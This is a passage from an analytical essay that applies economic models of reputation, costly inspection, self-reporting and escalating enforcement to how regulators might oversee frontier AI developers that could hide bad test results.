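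The errors do accumulate as evidence. Özdoğan and Barlo (2020), in *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation*, note that Benabou and Laroque's insiders reveal their true type in the long run. With the numbers above, the belief typically takes about 28 assessments to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, which is seven years at four launches a year with one assessment each. This estimate also assumes that the overseer eventually learns whether each assessment was right. A developer that dishonestly blames the 6 runs on a software fault looks exactly like one that sincerely believes a fault caused them.

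### Good reputations wear out

The same noise affects developers that already have a good reputation. If the overseer is 99 percent sure that a developer is committed, one wrong assessment lowers that confidence only to 97 percent. A strategic developer with such a reputation can therefore hide something occasionally with almost no damage to it.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when others see only noisy signals of what a player does, it can't forever keep a reputation for conduct it would not choose if the game were played only once. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones. Once they are nearly certain that it is committed to that conduct, a single small lapse barely changes their beliefs, so it allows itself lapses. These accumulate, and the short-lived players almost surely learn that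 it was never committed. Under perfect monitoring it could keep the reputation, because the first lapse would reveal that it was not committed.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which applies to the player's total payoff as valued from the start, when the early rounds count most. Cripps and colleagues study what happens much later. The oldest relationships in the Kenyan rose trade held up less well than somewhat younger ones, which may be an example of reputation fading late in a relationship.

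Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation must continually renew the uncertainty about types. Companies renew it themselves when they change their chief executive or lose the head of their safety team. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance at each launch that such a change makes the developer as unknown as it was at the start, when the overseer's belief was 0.5. An overseer that was 99 percent sure of the developer, and then checked nothing for ten launches, should be only 79 percent sure. This makes the old record less valuable, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep proving itself.

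Reputations can also last when past behavior is forgotten, but the result is worse. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which the short-lived players see only the recent past. The strategic player behaves well until its visible record is clean, exploits the trust this brings, and starts again. If an overseer's staff change often and newcomers read only the files from the last three launches, a developer could do the same.

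### When a true report looks bad

Even a careful developer that wants only to be recognised as careful may hold back the truth. Suppose careful developers find a serious fault before 10 percent of their launches and careless ones before 40 percent. If the overseer thinks both kinds are equally common and that everyone reports honestly, a reported fault lowers the probability it assigns to the developer being careful from 0.5 to 0.2, while a report of no fault raises it to 0.6.

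The developer with the 6 runs may therefore leave them out to avoid looking careless, even if its tests were unusually thorough and it means to fix the problem quietly. Hiding faults also makes the developers that report them look worse. If careful developers hide half of the faults they find, the overseer will see only a 0.11 chance that a developer reporting one is careful.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that reputation can silence even an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, when the decision maker suspects the adviser of bias towards one course of action. For example, officials might suspect that an outside evaluator always wants launches delayed. Its tests are right 90 percent of the time, and the officials initially think the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A biased evaluator would always sound the alarm. If the officials think there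 is a 50 percent chance that the evaluator is biased, a warning raises their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to only 63 percent. If they are 90 percent sure that the evaluator is unbiased, the same warning raises the estimate to 83 percent.

A good evaluator therefore has a reason to protect its reputation, so that officials will listen when a more dangerous model comes along. Because biased evaluators give more warnings, any warning lowers the reputation of whoever gives it, even if it later proves correct. The good evaluator may then keep quiet about the 6 runs. Morris finds that if the good evaluator cares enough about future decisions compared with the present one, no informative equilibrium exists in the first round, meaning officials learn nothing from either kind of evaluator.

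Whether an honest developer overreports or underreports faults depends on what the overseer suspects. If the overseer fears that a developer calls every model safe, an honest developer can set itself apart by reporting faults it doesn't believe in. If the overseer fears carelessness, the developer does better to report too few faults.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which concern for reputation destroys the whole value of a relationship. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) goes through it step by step. A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did, but not whether the cars needed them.

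After enough engine replacements in a row, customers would conclude that the mechanic is bad and stay away. Just before that point, a good mechanic will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine, to prove he isn't bad. The next customer foresees this and doesn't hire him. Customers therefore stay away one replacement earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the beginning. If the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one costs 2, a good mechanic with δ above 0.75 never gets hired, provided customers would always hire a mechanic they knew to be good.

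A complete collapse is unlikely between a developer and a regulator. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine show in *When is Reputation Bad?* that such a collapse depends on customers being free to stay away, and a regulator can't decline to oversee a developer. Ely and Välimäki also found that the parties can avoid the loss when all of them have long-run objectives. But even when the overseer can't leave and everyone has long-run objectives, a developer can be tempted to hide a fault that would make it look careless. That temptation could be strong in AI, where the overseer rarely knows how hard a developer looked for the faults it reports.

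An overseer could weaken that temptation by promising not to hold volunteered faults against a developer at the next launch. Morris points out that a decision maker may gain by committing to ignore what early advice reveals about the adviser, because good advisers then speak more freely. But the commitment also weakens advisers' concern for their reputations, which restrains biased advisers and helps to expose them. Either effect can be larger. A regulator that made such a promise would hear about more cases like the 6 runs, but it would have to treat a developer that reports a serious fault at every launch as if it had reported none.

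## How much checking is still needed, and what keeps the overseer doing it?

An overseer learns how honest a developer is only from the reports it checks, and the developer's fear of discovery depends largely on the same checks. In the earlier example, a patient developer (δ = 0.9) would gain 5 from concealment and valued the relationship at 10 per launch. The chance of discovery had to be at least 5.6 percent to deter it. If a close inspection would find the omission half the time and nobody else is likely to reveal it, the overseer has to inspect about one launch in nine, without letting the developer know in advance which ones.

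This assumes that the overseer will inspect. But if the threat of inspection works, the developer reports everything, and each inspection takes weeks of staff time only to confirm what the overseer already knew. An overseer with a small staff will be tempted to skip the next one, and a developer that expects this has no reason to report honestly.

### Inspections that reveal nothing

Economists met this problem in tax collection. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), Reinganum and Wilde compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports an income below some level and nobody above it. They found that the cutoff rule always does at least as well. But Engineering & Science, a Caltech magazine, pointed out in a 1986 article on their work that under this rule the authority audits only people who have no incentive to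 lie. The audits bring in no extra money, but the authority still has to do them, or richer taxpayers would start claiming low incomes too. For AI, a report of no faults is the suspicious one, so the equivalent rule would be to inspect developers that report nothing wrong and leave alone those that volunteer bad results.

A cutoff rule works only if the authority can bind itself to follow it. A version of Özdoğan and Barlo's model of a regulator and a firm shows what happens in a single encounter if it can't. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1 and catches half of all violations. The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one. The regulator gains 1 from catching a violation and loses 4 if it misses one. If the firm always complied, the regulator would never inspect, and if the regulator never inspected, the firm would always violate. In the only equilibrium,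 the regulator inspects 40 percent of the time and the firm violates 40 percent of the time.

A bigger fine doesn't reduce violations. If the firm loses 9 instead of 4, the regulator inspects only 20 percent of the time, and the firm still violates 40 percent of the time. The regulator inspects only if violations are common enough to justify the cost of inspecting, and the fine doesn't change that cost.

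Repeated dealings can help keep the overseer inspecting, because the developer may stop being honest if the overseer skips an inspection. Ben-Porath and Kahneman, in *Communication in repeated games with costly monitoring*, proved that full compliance is possible without binding commitment, though only in the limit where the players become perfectly patient. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, found a way to achieve it with players of ordinary patience.

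### A schedule the developer can predict

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, applied here to AI, a developer is either compliant or not at each moment, and only the developer knows which. Shocks, such as retraining runs, occur at an average rate of λ (lambda) per unit of time. After a shock, a developer making full effort becomes compliant with probability α, and one making no effort always becomes noncompliant. Compliance doesn't change between shocks, so it is partly persistent. Effort costs the developer *c* per unit of time.

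The developer continuously tells the overseer whether it is compliant. The overseer can pay for an inspection, which reveals the developer's current state with certainty. It can also impose fines, which may stand for any treatment the developer dislikes. It can make the developer lose at most *B*, because the developer would rather leave than lose more. Both sides discount the future at rate *r*.

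Theorem 1 of the paper describes the lowest-cost equilibrium for the overseer in which the developer always makes full effort and tells the truth. While the developer reports that it is compliant, it pays nothing, and the overseer inspects at fixed intervals. When the developer reports a breach, the inspections stop, and it pays a one-off fine followed by a steady charge until it is compliant again. The inspection schedule then restarts. If an inspection exposed a false report, the developer would suffer the full loss *B*.

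The overseer knows what each inspection will find, because the developer has already told it the truth. It inspects anyway because, if it misses an inspection, the developer concludes that the overseer has stopped paying attention, and then stops making an effort itself. The overseer therefore has a reputation to protect, in the sense that it keeps the developer's good treatment by acting as expected. Inspections have to be predictable because the developer can notice a missed one only if it knows when it was due.

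The interval between inspections is the largest *T* that solves

(*B* − *c*/*r*)(1 − exp(−*rT*))λα − *c* exp(λ*T*)(exp(*rT*) − α) + *c*(1 − α) = 0,

where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. Behind the equation is a simple constraint. To keep the developer from sitting on a breach, the penalty for one has to grow as the inspection approaches, and the overseer must inspect by the time a breach would cost the developer everything it can lose.

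Let one unit of time be the gap between launches, or three months at four launches a year. A discount rate *r* of 0.1 then corresponds to a δ of about 0.9. With α = 0.9, *c* = 1, *B* = 30 and one shock per launch on average (λ = 1), the overseer has to inspect every 2.36 launches, or about every seven months. If *B* were below about 12.2, the developer would not make the effort even if everyone could see whether it was compliant. No inspection schedule would work then, because an overseer whose goodwill is worth little to the developer can't make up for that with more inspections.

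### Why early disclosure costs less

In this example, a developer that falls out of compliance right after an inspection and reports it pays almost no one-off fine. The fine is about 2.5 if the breach comes one launch after the inspection, 9.2 if it comes after two launches, and 13.8 if it comes just before the next inspection. The steady charge is about 1.6 per launch regardless of when the breach occurs.

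The early fine is low because the developer could instead stay silent and hope to return to compliance before the inspection. With seven months to go, a noncompliant developer that keeps making full effort has about an 82 percent chance of being compliant again on inspection day, and the overseer would never know it had lapsed. A heavy fine for disclosure would push the developer to stay silent. As the inspection gets closer, the odds worsen, so the overseer can charge more without making silence attractive. Because the fine rises, a developer also pays more if it delays disclosure. Achim and Knoepfle point to a similar scheme at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

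For the developer with the 6 bad runs, this suggests a small fine if it tells the overseer in the week it finds them, and a larger one for each month it waits. But the one-off fine would have to be small compared with the cost of a two-month delay, or the developer might quietly retrain the model and hope to finish before anyone looks.

### When compliance doesn't last

Inspections at fixed dates deter lax behaviour only if the effects of that behaviour are still present on the day. The chance that no shock has occurred by then is exp(−λ*T*), which shrinks quickly as shocks become more frequent. A developer that expects several shocks before the next inspection can be lax now and correct the effects later, so the overseer has to inspect more often. Very rare shocks are also a problem, because effort matters only when a shock arrives. The table varies λ and keeps the other numbers the same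 as before. Its last column is for an overseer that can commit to inspecting at random.

| Shocks per launch (λ) | Launches between fixed inspections | Average launches between random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 16.7 |

With two shocks per launch, the fixed interval falls from 2.36 launches to 1.48, or about four and a half months. With ten shocks per launch, it falls to about five weeks. Achim and Knoepfle prove that as λ grows without limit, so does the cost of fixed inspections.

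AI models probably belong near the bottom of the table. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal system that is retrained every day for a month. Such a system might go through dozens of shocks between launches, so fixed inspections of the model itself would have to be almost continuous. The table also understates the problem, because it is based on the assumption that an inspection always reveals the truth, and a few weeks of testing may miss what a developer has deliberately hidden.

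But other things at a developer change slowly, such as whether it keeps complete test logs or whether its safety team can stop a launch. A yearly inspection may be enough to deter neglect of these, since a company that dismantles its logging in March will have trouble rebuilding it in time for a June inspection. Good logs also solve part of the problem with fast-changing AI models. Inspections in Achim and Knoepfle's model show only the present state, but a log that the developer can't alter lets an inspector see in April what the AI did in February. An overseer that can't visit every few weeks should therefore care more about the records than about the AI model in use on the day of the inspection.

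### Random checks are cheaper but harder to promise

The last column of the table shows how much an overseer could save by inspecting at random. With one shock per launch, it would need an inspection only every 14.5 launches on average, or less than one every three years. Frequent shocks no longer push the cost up, because the next inspection could always come tomorrow and the developer never has a safe period in which to cut corners. The developer also needs no one-off fine to report a breach promptly. It therefore expects to pay less over the life of the relationship and has more to lose from a lie. (This doesn't contradict Reinganum and Wilde. Their cutoff rule uses differences between reports, and in this model every developer that claims to be compliant makes the same report.)

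Nobody can tell whether the overseer is keeping its promise. With one inspection per 14.5 launches on average, a compliant developer has a 58 percent chance of going two years without seeing one, even if the overseer is diligent. The developer would also see no inspections if the overseer had given up. Achim and Knoepfle show that without commitment, randomness can't save the overseer anything. If the overseer is free to inspect in either January or March, it will always prefer March unless inspecting late leads to something worse for it afterwards, such as more frequent inspections, and that extra burden cancels the saving.

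One of the two solutions they suggest is to have different bodies plan and carry out the inspections. In German banking supervision, for example, the European Central Bank or the national regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them. The body that decides on an inspection doesn't pay for it, so it has no reason to delay it. An outside firm hired to do both jobs would be tempted to delay inspections too.

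The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. The Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. No facility could predict when it would be inspected, but anyone could see that the agency was still carrying out inspections.

There are far too few frontier developers for that, but each of them runs many safety tests. An overseer could announce that at every launch it will ask for the full records of five tests, chosen at random from a complete list. The developer would notice if the overseer asked for only three, but couldn't predict which tests it would choose. If the developer had falsified one test out of 100, the overseer would have a 5 percent chance of picking it. That chance is enough to deter a patient developer, whose relationship with the overseer is worth 10 per launch, from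 cheating for a gain of up to 4.5. The list would need to be checked separately, for example against records of computer use, because the overseer can't pick runs that were left off it.

It also matters who notices when the overseer skips inspections. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, only the developer notices, and it responds by no longer making an effort, which hurts the public as well as the overseer. A real developer may be glad of a missed inspection and say nothing. The model also assumes that a breakdown is worse for the overseer than doing the inspections. That may not be true for an individual official, because the harm could take years to appear, while the savings from skipping inspections show up in this year's budget. By 2018, when the first 737 MAX crashed, the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work.

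Someone other than the developer should therefore be able to see whether inspections take place. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's earlier paper, *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, supports this in a more abstract setting. It shows that if at least two others observe each player and can announce what they saw, very patient players can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. With only one observer, nobody could contradict a false announcement. For AI, a legislature or a second overseer could receive the inspection schedule and a note of each completed visit, without seeing the confidential findings.

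### Should inspections become rarer as trust grows?

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the overseer waits just as long before inspecting again after the twentieth clean inspection as after the first. It already knows that the developer is self-interested, so it learns nothing about the developer's character from a clean result. In Lukyanov's model, by contrast, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is strategic or committed to honesty, so it checks less and less often as confirmed messages build trust. It checks mainly when its belief in the sender's honesty is below a cutoff.

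How much an overseer should cut back on checking depends on the harm a hidden fault could do. Suppose a serious fault turns up before one launch in ten, a strategic developer would always hide it, and an inspection would find it. If the overseer is 74 percent sure that the developer is committed, an inspection has a 2.6 percent chance of uncovering a hidden fault, so it is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is at least 38 times its cost. At 99 percent, the harm must be 1,000 times the cost. That threshold would justify much less checking for a minor product defect, but the harm from a model that might help someone build a weapon may easily exceed it. A strategic developer that knows checks will taper off also has a good reason to behave well until they do.

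Lukyanov also finds that when a check exposes a lie, a limited period of visible punishment, such as compulsory checks for several rounds, can support the same pattern of checking and honesty as permanently ending the relationship. This is useful for overseers of AI, who can hardly stop dealing with a leading developer.

The overseer's own reputation could in principle replace some inspections. In Özdoğan and Barlo's model, firms suspect that the regulator may be a tough type that always inspects. In the numerical example above, a firm complies once it thinks this is at least 40 percent likely. If firms start at 10 percent, two caught violations in a row raise that figure to 62.5 percent, because each multiplies it by 2.5. From then on firms comply, and an ordinary regulator can stop inspecting without anyone finding out. If each firm deals with the regulator only once and considers only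 its immediate profit, a patient regulator can rely on its reputation forever.

A regulator can't rely on its reputation for toughness with a patient firm that keeps coming back. Özdoğan and Barlo assume that such a firm occasionally tries a violation, if only by accident. If the regulator has stopped checking, the violation goes unpunished and the firm becomes less convinced that the regulator is tough, while the regulator still thinks its reputation is intact. In the example, two unnoticed violations lower the firm's belief that the regulator is tough from 62.5 to 29 percent, well below the level that keeps it honest. Özdoğan and Barlo prove that when both sides are patient, no equilibrium leads to nearly permanent good behaviour. Their proof needs the occasional violations, and they leave open whether good behaviour could last without them.

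Frontier developers are much more like the returning firm. One that leaves a trivial result out of a report and never hears about it has run this kind of experiment, perhaps without meaning to. Achim and Knoepfle's overseer avoids the problem because the developer sees every inspection, whereas Özdoğan and Barlo's firm sees only whether the regulator caught something. So an inspection deters more if the developer knows it took place, even when it found nothing. Staff turnover makes the problem worse. In an extension of Özdoğan and Barlo's model, if regulators change often enough, none finds it worthwhile to build a reputation that would keep firms honest.

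### Simulating trust in AI

Some researchers have modelled this problem specifically for AI. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often. The checkers are users, and the regulator appears only as a fixed penalty for unsafe products. Each user deals with a developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product without checking, some never adopt it, and some check every round and leave if it proves unsafe. A fourth group checks every round until it has seen three safe ones, then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth group checks every round until it has seen three unsafe ones, then distrusts the developer and checks only occasionally. Successful strategies spread because others copy them.

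In the main simulations, a safe product is worth 4 per round to the user and a sale is worth 4 to the developer. Safety costs the developer 0.5, but the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1, so the penalty alone can't keep developers making safe products. When the cost of checking is low, users check enough to keep products safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stop checking, developers switch to unsafe products, and users then abandon the technology.

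The overseer's temptation to skip inspections drives these collapses too. With a safe developer, a user who never checks earns 4 per round, while one who trusts but sometimes checks earns a little less, so users copy those who never check and checking dies out. At these payoffs, unsafe products become profitable once about 89 percent of adopting users never check. The one in nine who sometimes check can protect everyone else, but each of them would earn more by stopping. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the safe outcome is stable even when nobody checks.

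Bashir and colleagues then replaced imitation with trial-and-error learning, using simple programs to represent 100 users and 100 developers. Safety survived higher checking costs when the programs tried random actions more often. At a checking cost of 2, 56 percent of developers were still safe when one choice in ten was random, but safety collapsed when only one in a hundred was. Random choices keep a few users checking even when it isn't worth the cost, and a legal duty to carry out a minimum number of inspections could do the same for an overseer. However, the result depends on the generous assumption that a user who checks can see at once whether the product is unsafe, which the overseer of the 6 bad runs cannot do.

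Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, made the regulator a player alongside the user and the developer, and had language models play all three. In each game, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played every role after reading a description of the payoffs. The user chose whether to trust the product, the developer whether to comply with the rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. The models played both one-round and ten-round games.

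The regulator has a commitment problem because, if the user trusts a compliant developer, the regulator earns 4 by being lenient and only 3.5 by enforcing the rules. In a second version, the user knows the regulator's reputation and trusts the product only if the regulator is strict. Leniency then earns the regulator nothing, so it does better by enforcing the rules if enforcement costs only a little (0.5), but not if it costs 5.

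In single games with cheap enforcement, GPT-4o behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. Its players were more trusting and compliant when the user's trust depended on the regulator. The same condition made Mistral Large's players distrustful, noncompliant and lenient. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Mistral Large's regulators also tended to become lenient when enforcement was expensive and the other players were behaving well, a lapse that theory would predict.

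Since changing the model can reverse the result, these games are poor evidence of how human officials would behave. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model has a profound effect, and suggest that the players may be responding to attitudes picked up from their training data as well as the stated payoffs. Bashir and colleagues' simulations are easier to interpret because a collapse in safety can be traced to the payoffs that caused it, but those payoffs are invented. The language-model games would be more directly useful to an agency that planned to let AI agents decide when to inspect, because it could test whether its chosen model keeps inspecting after a long series of clean results.

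## Do formal rules and penalties strengthen cooperation or weaken it?

A law could fine a developer for hiding the 6 runs and require its overseer to keep inspecting. Both measures seem to add to the incentives the relationship already provides, but laws can also weaken those incentives. The better off a law would leave the two sides if they stopped trusting each other, the less they have to lose by breaking their word.

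### When a better fallback destroys trust

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) works this out for a firm and a worker. As in Watson's example of the three projects, the firm can see what the worker contributes but a court can't, so the firm can only promise a bonus for it informally. The firm can also write an enforceable contract based on an imperfect measure, such as the repairs a mechanic sells. When Sears paid its mechanics this way, they misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs.

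If the firm withholds an informal bonus the worker has earned, the worker never believes such a promise again, but will still work under the enforceable contract if it pays enough. The firm's relationship value *v* is therefore its profit with both kinds of contract minus its profit with the enforceable contract alone.

The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, scaled so that a success by the worker is worth 1,000 to the firm. The measure multiplies the true effect of the worker's effort by a factor that averages 1, and the number in brackets is the variance of that factor, called the measure's distortion. The firm's discount rate is 8 percent, so *v* in every future period is worth 12.5*v* today, and the worker can't trust the firm to pay a bonus larger than 12.5*v*.

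| Enforceable measure | Profit after a breakdown | Profit with trust | *v* | Largest credible informal bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 694 |
| Very poor (4) | 0 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 732 |
| Poor (2) | 7.8 | 52.6 | 44.8 | 560 |
| Fair (1) | 21.7 | 28.1 | 6.4 | 80 |
| Good (0.5) | 35.6 | 35.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect (0) | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0 | 0 |

A very poor measure helps slightly. The firm would lose money if it relied on the measure alone, so a breakdown of trust would cost it as much as with no measure, but the measure adds a little incentive while trust lasts. A moderately good measure halves the profit compared with no measure. The firm would gain by promising never to fall back on it, but the worker has no reason to believe that promise, because the firm would want to use the measure after a breakdown.

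An overseer might promise a quick review to a developer that volunteers bad results. This promise is like the informal bonus. The developer has less reason to believe it if the overseer can manage fairly well without the developer's candour, by demanding documents and using standard tests.

A law can also weaken the developer's incentive to cooperate. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 per launch to a developer, and a new law reduces this value to 4 by letting any developer, trusted or not, launch after filing a standard set of documents. At δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, the largest gain from concealment that the developer would resist falls from 18 to 7.2. If the law instead raises the value of being trusted to 15 by sending an inspector to every launch by a developer that has misled its overseer, the limit rises from 18 to 27.

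Economists don't know whether formal rules more often strengthen cooperation or weaken it. Gil and Zanarone (2018), in *On the determinants and consequences of informal contracting*, reviewed the field evidence and found support for most of the theory of informal contracting, but no clear answer on whether formal contracts replace informal ones or support them. Penalties may weaken a manager's own wish to obey the law or cooperate with regulators. *Certainty of Punishment* cites research showing that financial incentives, particularly small ones, can crowd out this motivation.

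### How a small penalty can deter more than it seems to

The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it found, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed a model to explain this, in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups. Firms in the good group face few inspections and small fines, but a firm that fails an inspection moves to the bad group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are larger. A firm in the bad group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the good group.

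*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) assigns values to the model's parameters. The chance of inspection is 20 percent in the good group and 50 percent in the bad one, and the fine is 50 in the good group and 300 in the bad one. In one version, compliance costs 200 per period, δ is 0.9, and a firm in the bad group that passes an inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning to the good group.

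In a single encounter, a firm in the bad group would violate, because the expected fine is 150 and compliance costs 200. But a firm that always violates never leaves the bad group, and its fines have a present value of 1,500. If it complies whenever it is in the bad group and violates whenever it is in the good one, its total cost falls to 877. It would follow this plan even if compliance cost as much as 352 per period, more than twice the expected fine, an effect economists call leverage.

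The scheme works because firms want to return to the good group, where the expected fine for a violation is only 10. Any firm whose compliance costs are higher than that violates while it is in the good group. The firm in the example spends 69 percent of its time there, violating throughout. An overseer that copied this scheme could get less honest reports from the developers it trusted than from those it didn't.

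Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. An AI overseer can only guess at some of these costs, such as what a developer would lose from a two-month delay.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students, each of whom made 61 choices to comply or violate. At a compliance cost of 200, the model predicts that players in the bad group will always comply if a clean inspection gives them a 90 percent chance of escape, and never comply if it gives them a 10 percent chance. These players violated 37 percent of the time with the 90 percent chance and 49 percent of the time with the 10 percent chance, so a better chance of escape reduced violations, but much less than predicted. Players in the good group violated 89 percent of the time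 when the chance of escape from the bad group was 90 percent, close to the predicted 100 percent.

Inspecting past conduct may deter cheating more than threatening closer inspection in future. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by Alm and colleagues in which players caught cheating on taxes could face guaranteed audits of either later periods or earlier ones. Players complied less when the audits covered later periods, because they could cheat until caught and then comply for two periods. That strategy didn't work when the audits covered earlier periods. Pollution regulators often can't check last year's emissions, but an AI overseer could read last year's test logs if the developer had to keep them.

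### Start with cooperation, escalate and forgive

In 1984, the political scientist John Scholz modelled regulatory enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firm can follow the purpose of the rules or evade them, and the agency can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule to the letter. In a single encounter, the firm does best by exploiting a flexible agency, and the agency does best by prosecuting a firm that has openly shown its problems. So the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly, although both would prefer compliance and flexibility. With repeated dealings, the agency can get the better outcome by starting flexible, turning strict if the firm evades the rules, and becoming flexible again once the firm has put things right.

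Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arrange a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings, civil fines and criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of a firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base, partly because firms know about the penalties at the top. A regulator that begins with punishment antagonises firms that would have cooperated, while one that only persuades lets other firms take advantage of it. A regulator that can escalate doesn't need to know in advance which kind of firm it faces.

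An overseer that discovered the 6 missing runs might first ask for a corrected report. If the developer stalled, the overseer could demand the full logs, then fine it, and then restrict the model. If the developer handed over the logs and changed how it decides which tests to report, the overseer would go back to treating it as usual.

Forgiveness is important because inspectors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a model by Greenberg that adds a third group, for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. Adding this group sharply reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period.

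Escalation doesn't work if firms think the regulator would never use its top sanction. Withdrawing a leading AI model would disrupt the work of its customers, possibly including the government, so a developer may doubt that the European Commission's AI Office would do it over an incomplete report. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend having many intermediate sanctions, so that the next step is always one the regulator could plausibly take. An overseer might suspend one feature or stop sales to new customers for a month before considering withdrawal.

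Critics also point out that the first breach may be catastrophic. Supporters reply that regulators should start with persuasion only by default, and can start with stronger measures when the danger is great. This helps only if the regulator knows about the danger.

A regulator with this much discretion may also treat similar offences differently. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of Harrington's puzzle, which is that an agency tolerates violations in some areas to win more compliance in others. Such bargains may help an agency with few resources, but outsiders can't easily tell them from favouritism. This is one reason Ayres and Braithwaite want public-interest groups to have access to the regulator's information.

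### Why confession should cost less than discovery

Kaplow and Shavell explain in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* why the law should fine violators less if they report themselves. Suppose the fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20 percent, so violators who keep quiet expect to pay 20. If the fine for those who report is 19, violators will report, and the deterrent against committing the violation hardly changes. The authority no longer has to find these violators, and they pay a small, certain fine instead of risking a large one.

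The discount for self-reporting has to be steep when detection is unlikely. If the full fine is 100 and the chance of detection falls to 5 percent, a violator will report only if the fine for doing so is less than 5. For a similar reason, the fine for disclosure in Achim and Knoepfle's model of scheduled inspections rises as an inspection approaches.

The developer with the 6 runs also faces a two-month delay if it reports them. If it would lose 50 from the delay, then even when reporting carries no penalty, it will report only if the expected punishment for silence is above 50. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the punishment, including any damage to the relationship, would have to be above 250. An amnesty therefore needs either a heavy penalty for developers that don't use it or a way to reduce the loss from reporting, such as letting the developer launch on time with the affected feature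 switched off.

### What environmental regulators found

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that firms which disclosed their own violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded from this that firms which disclose violations deserve the lighter enforcement they receive.

The average hides differences between facilities. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events causing toxic pollution became less frequent at facilities with clean past records that had promised to police themselves, and that regulators scrutinised these facilities less. They found no evidence of either effect at facilities that had made the same promise but had worse records.

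Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but can't replace deterrence.

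These findings fit the idea of a regulator that checks often and rarely threatens. However, the companies chose whether to come forward, and some may have been about to improve anyway. Companies have used the Environmental Protection Agency's penalty reductions more for breaches of reporting rules than for serious emissions, so this record is weak evidence that a company would volunteer something as costly as the 6 runs.

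Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat offenders. The agency can label a plant a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines. One Texas oil refinery received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve led to a leak of benzene and other pollutants. When the refinery had another small release in 2012, the label doubled its fine. The refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring, and the agency removed the label in 2013.

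The economists used more than 2.3 million quarterly plant records to estimate what fines, inspections and investments cost plants, and then simulated different rules. Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage constant. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the label itself was as costly to a plant as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, perhaps because it hurt the plant's standing with its neighbours.

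Escalation also avoids fining plants before they have had a chance to fix a problem. Suppose a repair costs 8 and works 80 percent of the time. A flat fine must be at least 10 per period to make the repair worthwhile, and a plant that attempts the repair still pays the fine once before it takes effect and again if it fails. If the regulator fines only plants that haven't attempted a repair, a fine just above 8 is enough, and plants that respond pay no fine. By the same reasoning, an overseer should fine a developer for doing nothing about 6 bad runs, not for finding them.

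These results come from simulations and don't show whether escalation makes reports more honest. Blundell and colleagues treat plants' own reports as accurate, reasoning that the expected penalty for deceiving regulators is far greater than the penalty for an emissions violation. Admitting a fault may harm a frontier developer much more than the expected penalty for hiding it, and the prospect of harsher treatment after a first violation could give the developer another reason to hide one.

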